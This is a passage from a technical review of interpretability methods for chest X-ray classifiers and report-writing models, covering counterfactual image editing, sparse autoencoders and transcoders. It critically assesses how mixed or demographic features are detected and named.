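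| Prediction after removing the text | Prediction after ablating the head | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes in a similar way | The head carries much of the text's effect |
| Changes | Hardly changes | Other components carry the effect |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The classifier makes little use of the text |

This also weakens their claim that tests of the model's output cannot detect the text-reading heads. Ablation did not detect them, but comparing the model's output on films with and without text might.

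The sample was also small, with 123 spurious films and 77 others, so the three-head result is compatible with label changes being about 7 percentage points more common on the spurious films. Counting label changes also misses large shifts in score that don't cross a cut-off.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi also warn that fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour. After they fine-tuned every layer on 200 images, the share of spurious films rose from 61.5% to 62.5% (two films), but the average corner-to-lung ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2 (p = 0.009). The head's behaviour clearly persisted after this brief training, but these figures don't show that training strengthened it, and a clinical model would train on far more films.

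None of this shows that a single unit is polysemantic. Each head in ViT-Base outputs 64 numbers, and the study doesn't examine them separately. Some of these numbers might carry corner contrast and others information from the lungs.

### Editing sex and age out of a film

Sex and age affect the whole film, so inpainting one region can't remove them. In *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) trained networks to redraw ChestX-ray14 films with these attributes changed. An edit strength of 0 leaves the film unchanged, 0.5 is meant to make it neutral, and 1 is meant to give it the opposite attribute. A separate classifier, the "AI judge", predicts the attribute from the edited film.

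They compared two editors, one with a convolutional encoder and one with a transformer encoder. The table shows the judge's AUC and the figures they quote from Hu and colleagues, who designed the original convolutional version. On unedited films, the judge's AUC was 0.997 for sex and 0.941 for age.

| Editor | Sex, strength 0.5 | Sex, strength 1 | Age, strength 0.5 | Age, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
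| Convolutional, as reported by Hu and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Convolutional, retrained | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.933 |
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.016 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

The retrained convolutional editor barely affected either attribute. The transformer version did better, but an AUC of 0.83 for sex is still far from chance (0.5). At full strength, the AUC of 0.016 means that the judge nearly always ranks the sexes the wrong way round, so information about sex is still there in reversed form.

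The midpoint may not be neutral for individual films either. On one example film, the judge's probability that the patient was male stayed above 0.99 through the weaker edits, dropped to 0.196 at the next step and then fell to about 0.01. If the judge's prediction flips as abruptly on other films, an AUC of 0.83 could come from a mixture of flipped and unflipped films.

Solomon and colleagues also trained disease classifiers on the edited films. The average AUC across findings was 0.802 with the original films and 0.776 with films the transformer had edited for sex. With the convolutional edits, it was 0.493, no better than guessing. Those edits hardly changed the images, so loss of disease information is an unlikely explanation, and a fault in training or image handling seems more plausible. Hu and colleagues had reported much better results with the same kind of convolutional editor, so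 the comparison is weak evidence on whether transformers are better suited to the task. The transformer results come from a single training run.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, examine how the fairness of a model's predictions varies with how strongly the model encodes an attribute. They do this without editing X-rays. Their method tests a whole model, whereas testing one unit requires two versions of the same patient's X-ray. For that test, fully reversing the patient's apparent sex would work better than making it neutral, provided that the disease stays the same.

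### Counterfactual chest films

Counterfactual image generators are designed to produce such pairs. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, built one for MIMIC-CXR that can change sex, race, age or effusion. It first infers the patient's other individual features from the film, then changes the chosen attribute and redraws the film, keeping those features fixed.

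The generator relies on an assumed causal diagram in which age causes effusion, so making a patient older can also add an effusion. This may be realistic, but to test whether a unit responds to age itself, the researcher would also have to set the effusion status explicitly.

After the generator changed the patient's sex in an image, classifiers recognised the intended sex with an AUC of 1.000 and the effusion status with an AUC of 0.969. After it changed the patient's age, the AUC for effusion was 0.916. These figures may be too high, because De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues had fine-tuned the generator to satisfy classifiers of the same kind. The AUC for effusion after an effusion edit was 0.724 before fine-tuning and 0.982 after it.

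In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) compared four generators on ChestX-ray14, including their own, RadCF, and a hierarchical autoencoder of the type that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used. The table shows how often classifiers found the intended sex and the original effusion status after the generators edited images to change the patient's sex.

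| Generator | Intended sex | Effusion status preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 98.1% | 66.5% |
| Diffusion model | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| Image-space flow | 81.8% | 88.7% |
| RadCF | 96.4% | 80.7% |

None of the four scores well on both. Some apparent changes in effusion may be mistakes by the classifier that checked the films, but a test of a unit would still have to allow for them. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when a film shows effusion and 0 when it doesn't, and a sex edit wrongly adds effusion to 19% of films that had none. The unit's average output on those films rises by 0.19, so the unit appears to respond to sex.

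Running the edit in both directions helps expose this error. If a unit responds to female sex, its activity should rise when a man's film is changed to a woman's and fall when a woman's is changed to a man's. A rise in both cases would suggest a false response. This check could fail if the generator has learned that effusion is more common in one sex and adds it more often when editing towards that sex.

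Xing and colleagues also used view changes to expose a shortcut in a classifier's output. They trained ten effusion classifiers on data with increasingly strong artificial links between effusion and whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back. As the link grew stronger, the share of films whose effusion prediction changed when the view was edited rose from 11% to 47%. The classifiers' AUCs on real films stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and did not clearly reveal the shortcut. View edits preserved effusion status only 72.6% of the time, so some predictions could have changed because the edit altered the effusion itself, but that alone wouldn't explain the rise.

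None of these generator studies measures a single unit's response to an edit. This would require little more than recording the unit's activity on both versions of each film. The clavicle kernels EV and OT would be good candidates, since changing the view while holding effusion fixed would test whether they respond to the patient's position. RadCF could help test units that may respond to devices, such as unit 436. It can add or remove support devices on films from another dataset, BRAX, though it achieved the intended result only 72.9% of the time.

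Nobody can check a counterfactual against a real film of the same patient with the opposite sex. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) makes this point about CheXpert, where the true causal effects are unknown. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025), which edits MIMIC-CXR films, warns that good scores alone don't establish causal validity. If women in the training data have drains more often than men, a generator may add a drain when it changes a man's film to a woman's. A unit that responds to drains would then appear to respond to sex, as it can on real films.

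Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, changing something inside a model and having a generator draw the corresponding film. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) does this with features for cardiomegaly and pacemakers from a sparse autoencoder. Raising the activation of a single unit in the same way might show both concepts that it mixes. But the generator learned from real films, where pacemakers and large hearts often appear together, so it could draw a large heart even for a unit that responds only to pacemakers.

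## Separating mixed units with sparse autoencoders

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* takes its cardiomegaly and pacemaker features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), not from individual units of the image encoder. An SAE is a second network that researchers train on the encoder's activations while leaving the encoder unchanged. It rewrites those activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active on any one film. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to a single concept, even where the encoder's units respond to several.

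### How a wider code separates concepts

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activations *x* of *n* units into a code *h* of *m* features, with *m* usually several times larger than *n*. The decoder turns the code back into activations:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,h+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature in the original layer. Training minimises

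$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i h_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature and so pushes most features to zero. Researchers often fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to match.

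An invented layer with two units and three concepts shows why the extra features help. (The units can be negative, as in an embedding without a final ReLU.)

| Film shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | SAE code: effusion, pacemaker, fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Pacemaker | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Old rib fracture | −1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

Unit 1 has the same value for effusion and for a pacemaker. Two units are too few for each of the three concepts to have its own, but an SAE with three features can represent each concept with a separate feature. In the SAE that produces the codes in the table, each feature's encoder weights are twice its direction and every bias is −1. On the effusion film, the effusion feature receives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The pacemaker feature receives 2 × 0.28 − 1 = −0.44, which the ReLU sets to zero.

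The decoder also shows which features are mixed in the original unit. The row of *W*<sub>dec</sub> for unit 1 is (0.8, 0.8, −1), so effusion and pacemakers both raise the unit. In a real classifier, a unit with large entries for both a drain feature and a trapped-air feature would be a good candidate for the tests described earlier.

The separation is less reliable when concepts appear together. A film with both an effusion and a pacemaker has activations (1.6, 0). The two separate features reproduce these activations with a value of 1 each, at a penalty of 2λ. A fourth feature pointing along unit 1 reproduces them alone with a value of 1.6, at a penalty of 1.6λ. If many patients have both, the penalty favours a conjunctive feature for the combination. The effusion feature can then stay at zero on films that also show a pacemaker. Researchers call it absorption when a specific feature takes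 over some of the cases that a more general feature should cover.

The penalty also makes active features too weak. If a feature's correct value is 1 and its direction doesn't overlap with the others, the loss is lowest at 1 − λ/2. A response weaker than λ/2 disappears from the code, although the original unit still passes it to later layers. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, the 2024 study that brought SAEs to chest radiographs, reduces this bias with a gated encoder. One part of the encoder selects the active features, another estimates their strength, and the penalty applies only to the first part. A language model described each feature using the reports of the films that activated it most. To write a report for a new film, it combined the descriptions of that film's active features.

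### MedSAE

Renzulli and colleagues posted the first version of *MedSAE* on 30 October 2025. They trained an SAE on the last layer of MedCLIP's image encoder, using CheXpert films, and expanded the layer's 512 coordinates to 8,192 features. The SAE accounts for 98% of the variance in the embeddings with about 16 features active per film. About 30% of the features are dead (never active), which leaves roughly 5,700. A revised version has the same main figures and adds a control experiment, a check on linearity and a discussion of limitations.

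The drop in mean entropy from 2.38 to 2.25 bits is small, equivalent to going from equal correlation with about 5.2 labels to equal correlation with about 4.8. Renzulli and colleagues also measured it on the same test films they used to choose the SAE. Rare activity can also lower a feature's entropy. If each test film had one label, a feature active by chance on a single film would score 2.85 bits, well below the 3.4 bits of a feature with random activity on every film. If features were active on the test films at the overall rate, the average live feature was active on about eight of them.

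To name the features, the researchers gave MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, 30 films per feature: the 15 with the highest activations and 15 from the middle of the range. To test each name, they gave MedGemma 30 films that activated the feature and 30 that didn't, and asked which ones matched the name. Twenty-one SAE features with different names reached 70% accuracy, while only two of MedCLIP's own coordinates did.

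The count of 21 against 2 is not by itself evidence that a typical SAE feature is easier to name, because the SAE also had many more candidates. Twenty-one of 5,700 live features is 0.37%, and two of 512 coordinates is 0.39%. The true rate for the SAE may be higher, since the list omits features with duplicate names, and the published distribution of accuracies shows more high scores for SAE features than for raw coordinates.

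Some of the 21 features may have scored well by chance. If MedGemma had guessed on every film, about 8 of the 5,700 features would have reached 70% accuracy and about 1 would have reached 73%. Eleven of the 21 reached 73%, so most of those eleven scores are probably not due to chance, but the four at exactly 70% could all be. In the revised version, the researchers also shuffled the names among the features, and accuracy fell.

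The other addition tests the assumption that MedCLIP combines features by summing them. The researchers placed two films in opposite corners of a blank canvas and checked whether the composite's embedding was a weighted sum of the films' separate embeddings. Across 100,000 pairs, the best weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the composite's embedding. This result supports the assumption only modestly, because the films on the canvas don't overlap, whereas a drain lies across the lung it is draining. The similarity could also be high if all MedCLIP embeddings point in roughly the same direction.

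### Pneumothorax, emphysema and tubes in one name

Eleven of the 21 names combine two or more findings, or a finding and a device. The table lists some of them, along with a "normal" feature whose name includes the patient's position. The last column gives a single concept that could explain each name.

| Feature | Accuracy | Name, shortened | Possible single concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1215 | 82% | Severe edema, air trapping, subcutaneous emphysema | Air in the chest wall |
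| 283 | 73% | Right pneumothorax, subcutaneous emphysema, lines or tubes | Chest drain |
| 85 | 73% | Diffuse interstitial lung disease, central venous lines | Film taken in intensive care |
| 1251 | 72% | Cardiac device, edema | Pacemaker |
| 5616 | 72% | Normal film, patient upright | Upright position |
| 1266 | 70% | Diffuse infiltrates, central line | Film taken in intensive care |

(Subcutaneous emphysema is air under the skin, interstitial disease affects the tissue between the air sacs, and a central venous line is a catheter in a large vein.)

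Feature 283 could be polysemantic, but the naming procedure makes that less likely. MedGemma was instructed to describe a concept shared by the films and to ignore films that didn't fit. If half of the films had shown only a drain and the other half only a pneumothorax, it would probably have named just one of the two. The combined name suggests that many of the films showed everything in it.

The feature could instead be conjunctive, since the sparsity penalty favours features for common combinations. It could also be confounded and respond only to drains. Patients with a drain usually have, or recently had, a pneumothorax, and air often leaks under the skin around the drain. Pedersen and colleagues' probes also suggested that MedCLIP is sensitive to drains.

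The naming prompt may also have produced some of the combinations. Its instructions to MedGemma were to be as specific as possible and to be "precise and creative". Very ill patients tend to have several findings and devices, so a specific description of their films will mention many of these whether or not the feature responds to them. The name of feature 1215 has high accuracy but is odd, because it combines edema, which is excess fluid, with two findings of trapped air. Air in the chest wall makes streaks across the whole film, and MedGemma may have misidentified these as edema.

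The accuracy figures are inconclusive. Feature 283 would score 73% if its name fitted only 14 of the 30 films that activated it and none of the other 30. The non-activating films were chosen at random, so few of them would show both a pneumothorax and tubes. A harder test would include films that show a drain without a pneumothorax, or a pneumothorax without a drain.

Edema with cardiomegaly appears in some form in four of the names (features 3826, 4214, 2862 and 4728). It is more natural to read this pair as a conjunction, as in the earlier heart failure example.

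Knowing where a feature is active would help to separate the explanations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines a pneumothorax classifier whose positive training films all show a chest drain. The study's SAE works on the embeddings of small patches, and a coloured overlay marks the patches where a feature is most active. The study then prompts a model to judge only the marked structure and decide whether it is a spurious cue, such as a drain, an ECG electrode or text in the image. An overlay on feature 283 might show activity along the tube or along the edge of the collapsed lung. MedSAE can't produce such an overlay directly, because its input is one embedding for the whole film. Patch-level overlays also need some caution, because attention layers can move information from one patch to another.

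### CXR-LanIC and its selection of features

A transcoder has the same encoder, sparse code and decoder as an SAE, but it doesn't reconstruct its own input. Its target is a different set of activations, usually from a later point in the model:

$$\lVert y-(W_{\text{dec}}\,h(x)+b_{\text{dec}})\rVert^2$$

Here *x* is the input to a stage of the model and *y* is that stage's output. An SAE feature describes what a layer contains, while a transcoder feature describes part of how the model computes *y* from *x*. In principle, a transcoder is therefore better suited to studying how a classifier uses a mixed unit.

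*CXR-LanIC* (October 2025) applies transcoders to the layer before the output of a classifier built on BiomedCLIP and trained on MIMIC-CXR. Each transcoder has 15,000 features and keeps only the 32 most active for each film. The researchers trained 100 transcoders, each on a different random 95% of the training films, which gave 1.5 million candidate features. Any two samples share about 90% of the training films, so many candidates are probably near copies of each other.

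Three filters reduce this number: a feature's most activating films must agree with each other, the feature must activate selectively, and the pattern must be clinically relevant. The number of remaining patterns is given as 500 to 1,000 in the method section, or less than 0.1% of the candidates, but as 5,000 in the abstract and experiments, including 400 for devices and 500 for artefacts. The agreement filter is also described in two ways, one requiring a language model to verify at least 80% agreement on new examples and the other relying on inspecting the films and comparing the text of their reports. The final section lists naming by a language model and checks by radiologists as future work.

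The agreement filter tends to remove the mixed features that a study of mixing needs to count. A feature that responds equally to effusions and pacemakers, on different films, has mixed top films and fails. The surviving features therefore look less mixed than the full set and can't be used to estimate how often a transcoder produces mixed features. Some mixing can still pass. If eight of a feature's top ten films show edema and two show only a pacemaker, the feature meets an 80% rule. A feature that responds only to drains also passes if all its top films show both a drain and a pneumothorax. The relevance filter creates a different bias, because reviewers gave priority to patterns related to the five target findings. They could reasonably have discarded a feature for age or breast tissue, even if the classifier used it.

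Another problem is that these transcoders receive the radiologist's report along with the image, while the classifier receives only the image. A feature could become active because the report mentions a chest tube, and help predict the classifier's activations without matching anything the classifier computes from the image.

### Features of a report-writing model

MAIRA-2 is a large multimodal model that writes the findings section of a radiology report. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the 4,096 coordinates of the middle layer of its language decoder. The inputs were mostly words from prompts and reports, with one position kept for each image, so many of the features respond to language rather than to the X-ray, including one that responds to the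 word "however".

GPT-4o, a general language model, named each feature from text alone, because the researchers doubted its ability to read chest films. It then used the names to predict which new text samples would activate the feature. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and about 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. A name vague enough to fit every sample would have an F1 of 0.67 (recall 1, precision 0.5), so nearly half of the names did worse than an uninformative one. Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the names tended to be too broad.

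Some of the better-scoring names still combine concepts. Feature 9876 covers both comparisons with earlier films and healed rib fractures (F1 0.86), which may go together because radiologists describe old fractures as unchanged. Feature 9561 combines chest tube removal with checks for pneumothorax (0.86), which also reflects how radiologists write. Feature 6987 covers congestion, cardiomegaly or pleural effusion (0.78).

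Bouzid and colleagues also tested how steering with a feature changes the report. They added or subtracted a multiple of the feature's decoder direction in the model's activations at every position, then used a language model to judge the changes. When they subtracted the direction of feature 6987 on one example film, the effusion, congestion and enlarged heart all disappeared from the report. This is better evidence than the feature's name that the three findings share a direction, although that direction could represent heart failure as a whole.

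Steering usually worked less well. Across 67 features and 7,906 studies, no feature produced only the intended change in more than 11.3% of reports. In about 35% of cases, nothing changed. Bouzid and colleagues give several examples of unintended changes:

| Feature | Steering | Change in the example report |
|---|---|---|
| 6412: pleural effusion | Added | A small effusion appeared, and so did possible atelectasis |
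| 3246: pacemaker leads | Added | A pacemaker appeared, a venous port disappeared, and the tip of a stomach tube moved to the heart |
| 9995: pacemaker | Subtracted | The pacemaker stayed, but calcification of the aorta disappeared |
| 10643: findings reported by telephone | Added | A pneumothorax and a second effusion appeared |

These side effects could mean the features are mixed, but the atelectasis could also appear because MAIRA-2 learned from reports in which it often occurs with effusion. Other changes could come from pushing the activations outside their normal range. The test can also count a working feature as a failure, because adding an effusion to a report that already describes one should change nothing. Features that were active more often had larger intended effects (a rank correlation of 0.40), which suggests that some of the failures come from features the SAE or MAIRA-2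 learned poorly.

### Splitting, absorption and the size of the code

A single concept is often split across several SAE features. Among the 61 MAIRA-2 features with an F1 above 0.85, Bouzid and colleagues found seven apparent repetitions, including two features for atelectasis and two for a raised diaphragm. The four MedSAE features for edema with an enlarged heart may be another example. This splitting makes it hard to check whether a classifier uses a concept, because removing one of the concept's features leaves the others in place.

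Some splits are useful, though. MedSAE has separate features for right-sided and left-sided effusions, which the CheXpert labels don't separate. To reduce unwanted splitting, Bouzid and colleagues used a type of SAE that trains nested codes of increasing size, so that the smallest has to cover the most general concepts. They later realised that they had reversed the order of the group sizes, and report that this seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable.

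Absorption is a greater danger for anyone using an SAE feature as a detector. Suppose 56% of effusion films also show a device, and a combined effusion-and-device feature activates on all of those films in place of the plain effusion feature. The plain feature would then activate on only 44% of effusion films. Every film that activates it would show an effusion, so it would look reliable, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model misses effusions in patients with devices. Looking at all the features active on the films with devices would correct the mistake.

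The size of the code affects how much mixing remains. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared a language model's own neurons with SAE features. For each of four grammatical categories, they listed the 80 most active neurons or features and measured how far the lists overlapped. The overlap fell from about 38% for the neurons to about 18% for an SAE with roughly 16,000 features, and an SAE with roughly 65,000 had less overlap still. They also scored how well each feature's activity separates the categories, from 0 to 1:

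| Representation | Average separation, grammatical categories |
|---|---|
| Model's own neurons | 0.343 |
| SAE, about 16,000 features | 0.539 |
| SAE, about 65,000 features | 0.600 |

Part of this gain comes from the scoring rule, which gives the maximum of 1 to any feature that is active for only one category. A rarely active feature can get that score by chance. The drop in overlap doesn't depend on this rule, so the improvement is probably real, but a wider code doesn't remove all the mixing.

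No theory gives the right size of sparse autoencoder for a chest X-ray model. Bouzid and colleagues found that a 16-fold expansion reconstructed the activations best, but they used a 4-fold expansion, partly because naming so many features would have cost too much. Which features a study reports, and how mixed they look, therefore depend partly on its budget.

### Names that a model both writes and grades

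MedGemma named the MedSAE features and then graded its own names, and GPT-4o did the same for MAIRA-2, so an error shared by both steps would go unnoticed. For example, if MedGemma confuses drains with pneumothorax, as MedCLIP might, it could name a drain feature "pneumothorax" and then correctly pick out the activating films by their drains. The wrong name would then score close to 100%.

MedSAE shuffles names between features to test whether any plausible name would score well. This doesn't rule out a shared error, because a wrong name that always goes with drains would also score worse when attached to another feature. Bouzid and colleagues used different patients for naming and grading, which prevents a name from fitting only the examples that produced it, but a shared error could still go undetected. Renzulli and colleagues acknowledge that medical experts still need to check the names.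 A simpler first step would be to grade the names against existing drain labels, without a language model.

### Do the features belong to the classifier?

An SAE can reconstruct a layer well without finding anything the model has learned. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested this on CT and MRI slices in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They trained SAEs on embeddings from BiomedParse, a biomedical image model, and from a copy with random weights.

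| Measure | Trained BiomedParse | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.890–0.941 | 0.587–0.915 |
| Score for features with one meaning | 0.036–0.394 | 0.038–0.202 |

The best SAE on the random network explained 91.5% of the variance, more than some of the SAEs on the trained one. But its features were much less useful for recognising anatomy. Across the 32 SAE settings used for each model, the random network's features had an AUC of 0.606 to 0.651, whereas the trained model's original embeddings reached 0.907. Features from a trained model therefore reflect something it learned. Wesp and colleagues say that the random network's features also score well below the trained models' for having a single meaning, but BiomedParse's range overlaps the random network's. Since an SAE can explain most of the variance even in a random network, the 98% that MedSAE explains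 is weak evidence that its features mean anything. A MedCLIP with random weights would be a useful comparison for MedSAE's 21 names.

Even a meaningful feature may not matter to the diagnosis. In a classifier with a linear last layer, such as CheXNet, this is easy to calculate. If *w<sub>c</sub>* lists the weights from all the units to finding *c*, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, the score before the sigmoid is

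$$b_c+w_c\cdot b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i h_i\,(w_c\cdot d_i)+w_c\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

Each active feature contributes *h<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>c</sub>* · *d<sub>i</sub>*), and the last term is the part of the score that the SAE misses. This term can be large even when the SAE explains 98% of the variance, because the classifier may rely on directions in which the activations vary little. A study of a chest classifier could report the size of this term along with the feature names.

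SAE features can also be more useful than neurons for changing a model. Fereidouni and colleagues suppressed one concept at a time in language models by weakening activations typical of that concept. In 38 of 40 comparisons, this affected the chosen concept more selectively when applied to SAE features than to the model's neurons. When they set the relevant activations to zero instead, SAE features were more selective in only 19 of 40. A feature can therefore still carry other concepts that the model needs, and removing it entirely damages them.

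Changing an SAE feature doesn't fix the underlying mixed unit. The original classifier still passes that unit's activation to its later layers unless someone replaces it with the edited reconstruction.

### Age, sex and race in SAE features

None of the chest X-ray studies reports testing whether its SAE or transcoder features respond to age, sex or race. Renzulli and colleagues used the 14 CheXpert labels, which include no patient characteristics. *CXR-LanIC* sorts its patterns into heart, lung, pleura, structure, device and artefact. Bouzid and colleagues group the MAIRA-2 features they considered for steering into devices, abnormal and normal findings, changes over time, and wording.

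*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* trained its SAE on RAD-DINO embeddings, from which Askari and Golnari could predict all three. If the SAE reconstructs the embeddings well, its features probably carry much of this information too. Information about sex, for example, could be in a single dedicated feature or spread across many disease features. The method for naming features relied on radiologists' reports, so it would be unlikely to reveal either.

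MAIRA-2 can also receive the patient's sex as text, because the reason for the examination may begin with a phrase such as "year old woman". A feature that differs between men and women could be responding to that phrase, so a test would have to remove the phrase first. Outside chest radiography, Wesp and colleagues gave their naming model each scan's metadata, including demographics, and report that some feature names mention demographics. Because the naming model was given the patient's age, a name that mentions age isn't evidence that the feature responds to it. The closest template for such a test is the partial correlation analysis of brain scans by Nerrise and colleagues, which included sex.

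Bouzid and colleagues have released their trained SAE and all its feature names. Anyone with access to MIMIC-CXR could compare each feature's activity in men and women with the same findings and devices, much as they would for a single unit.
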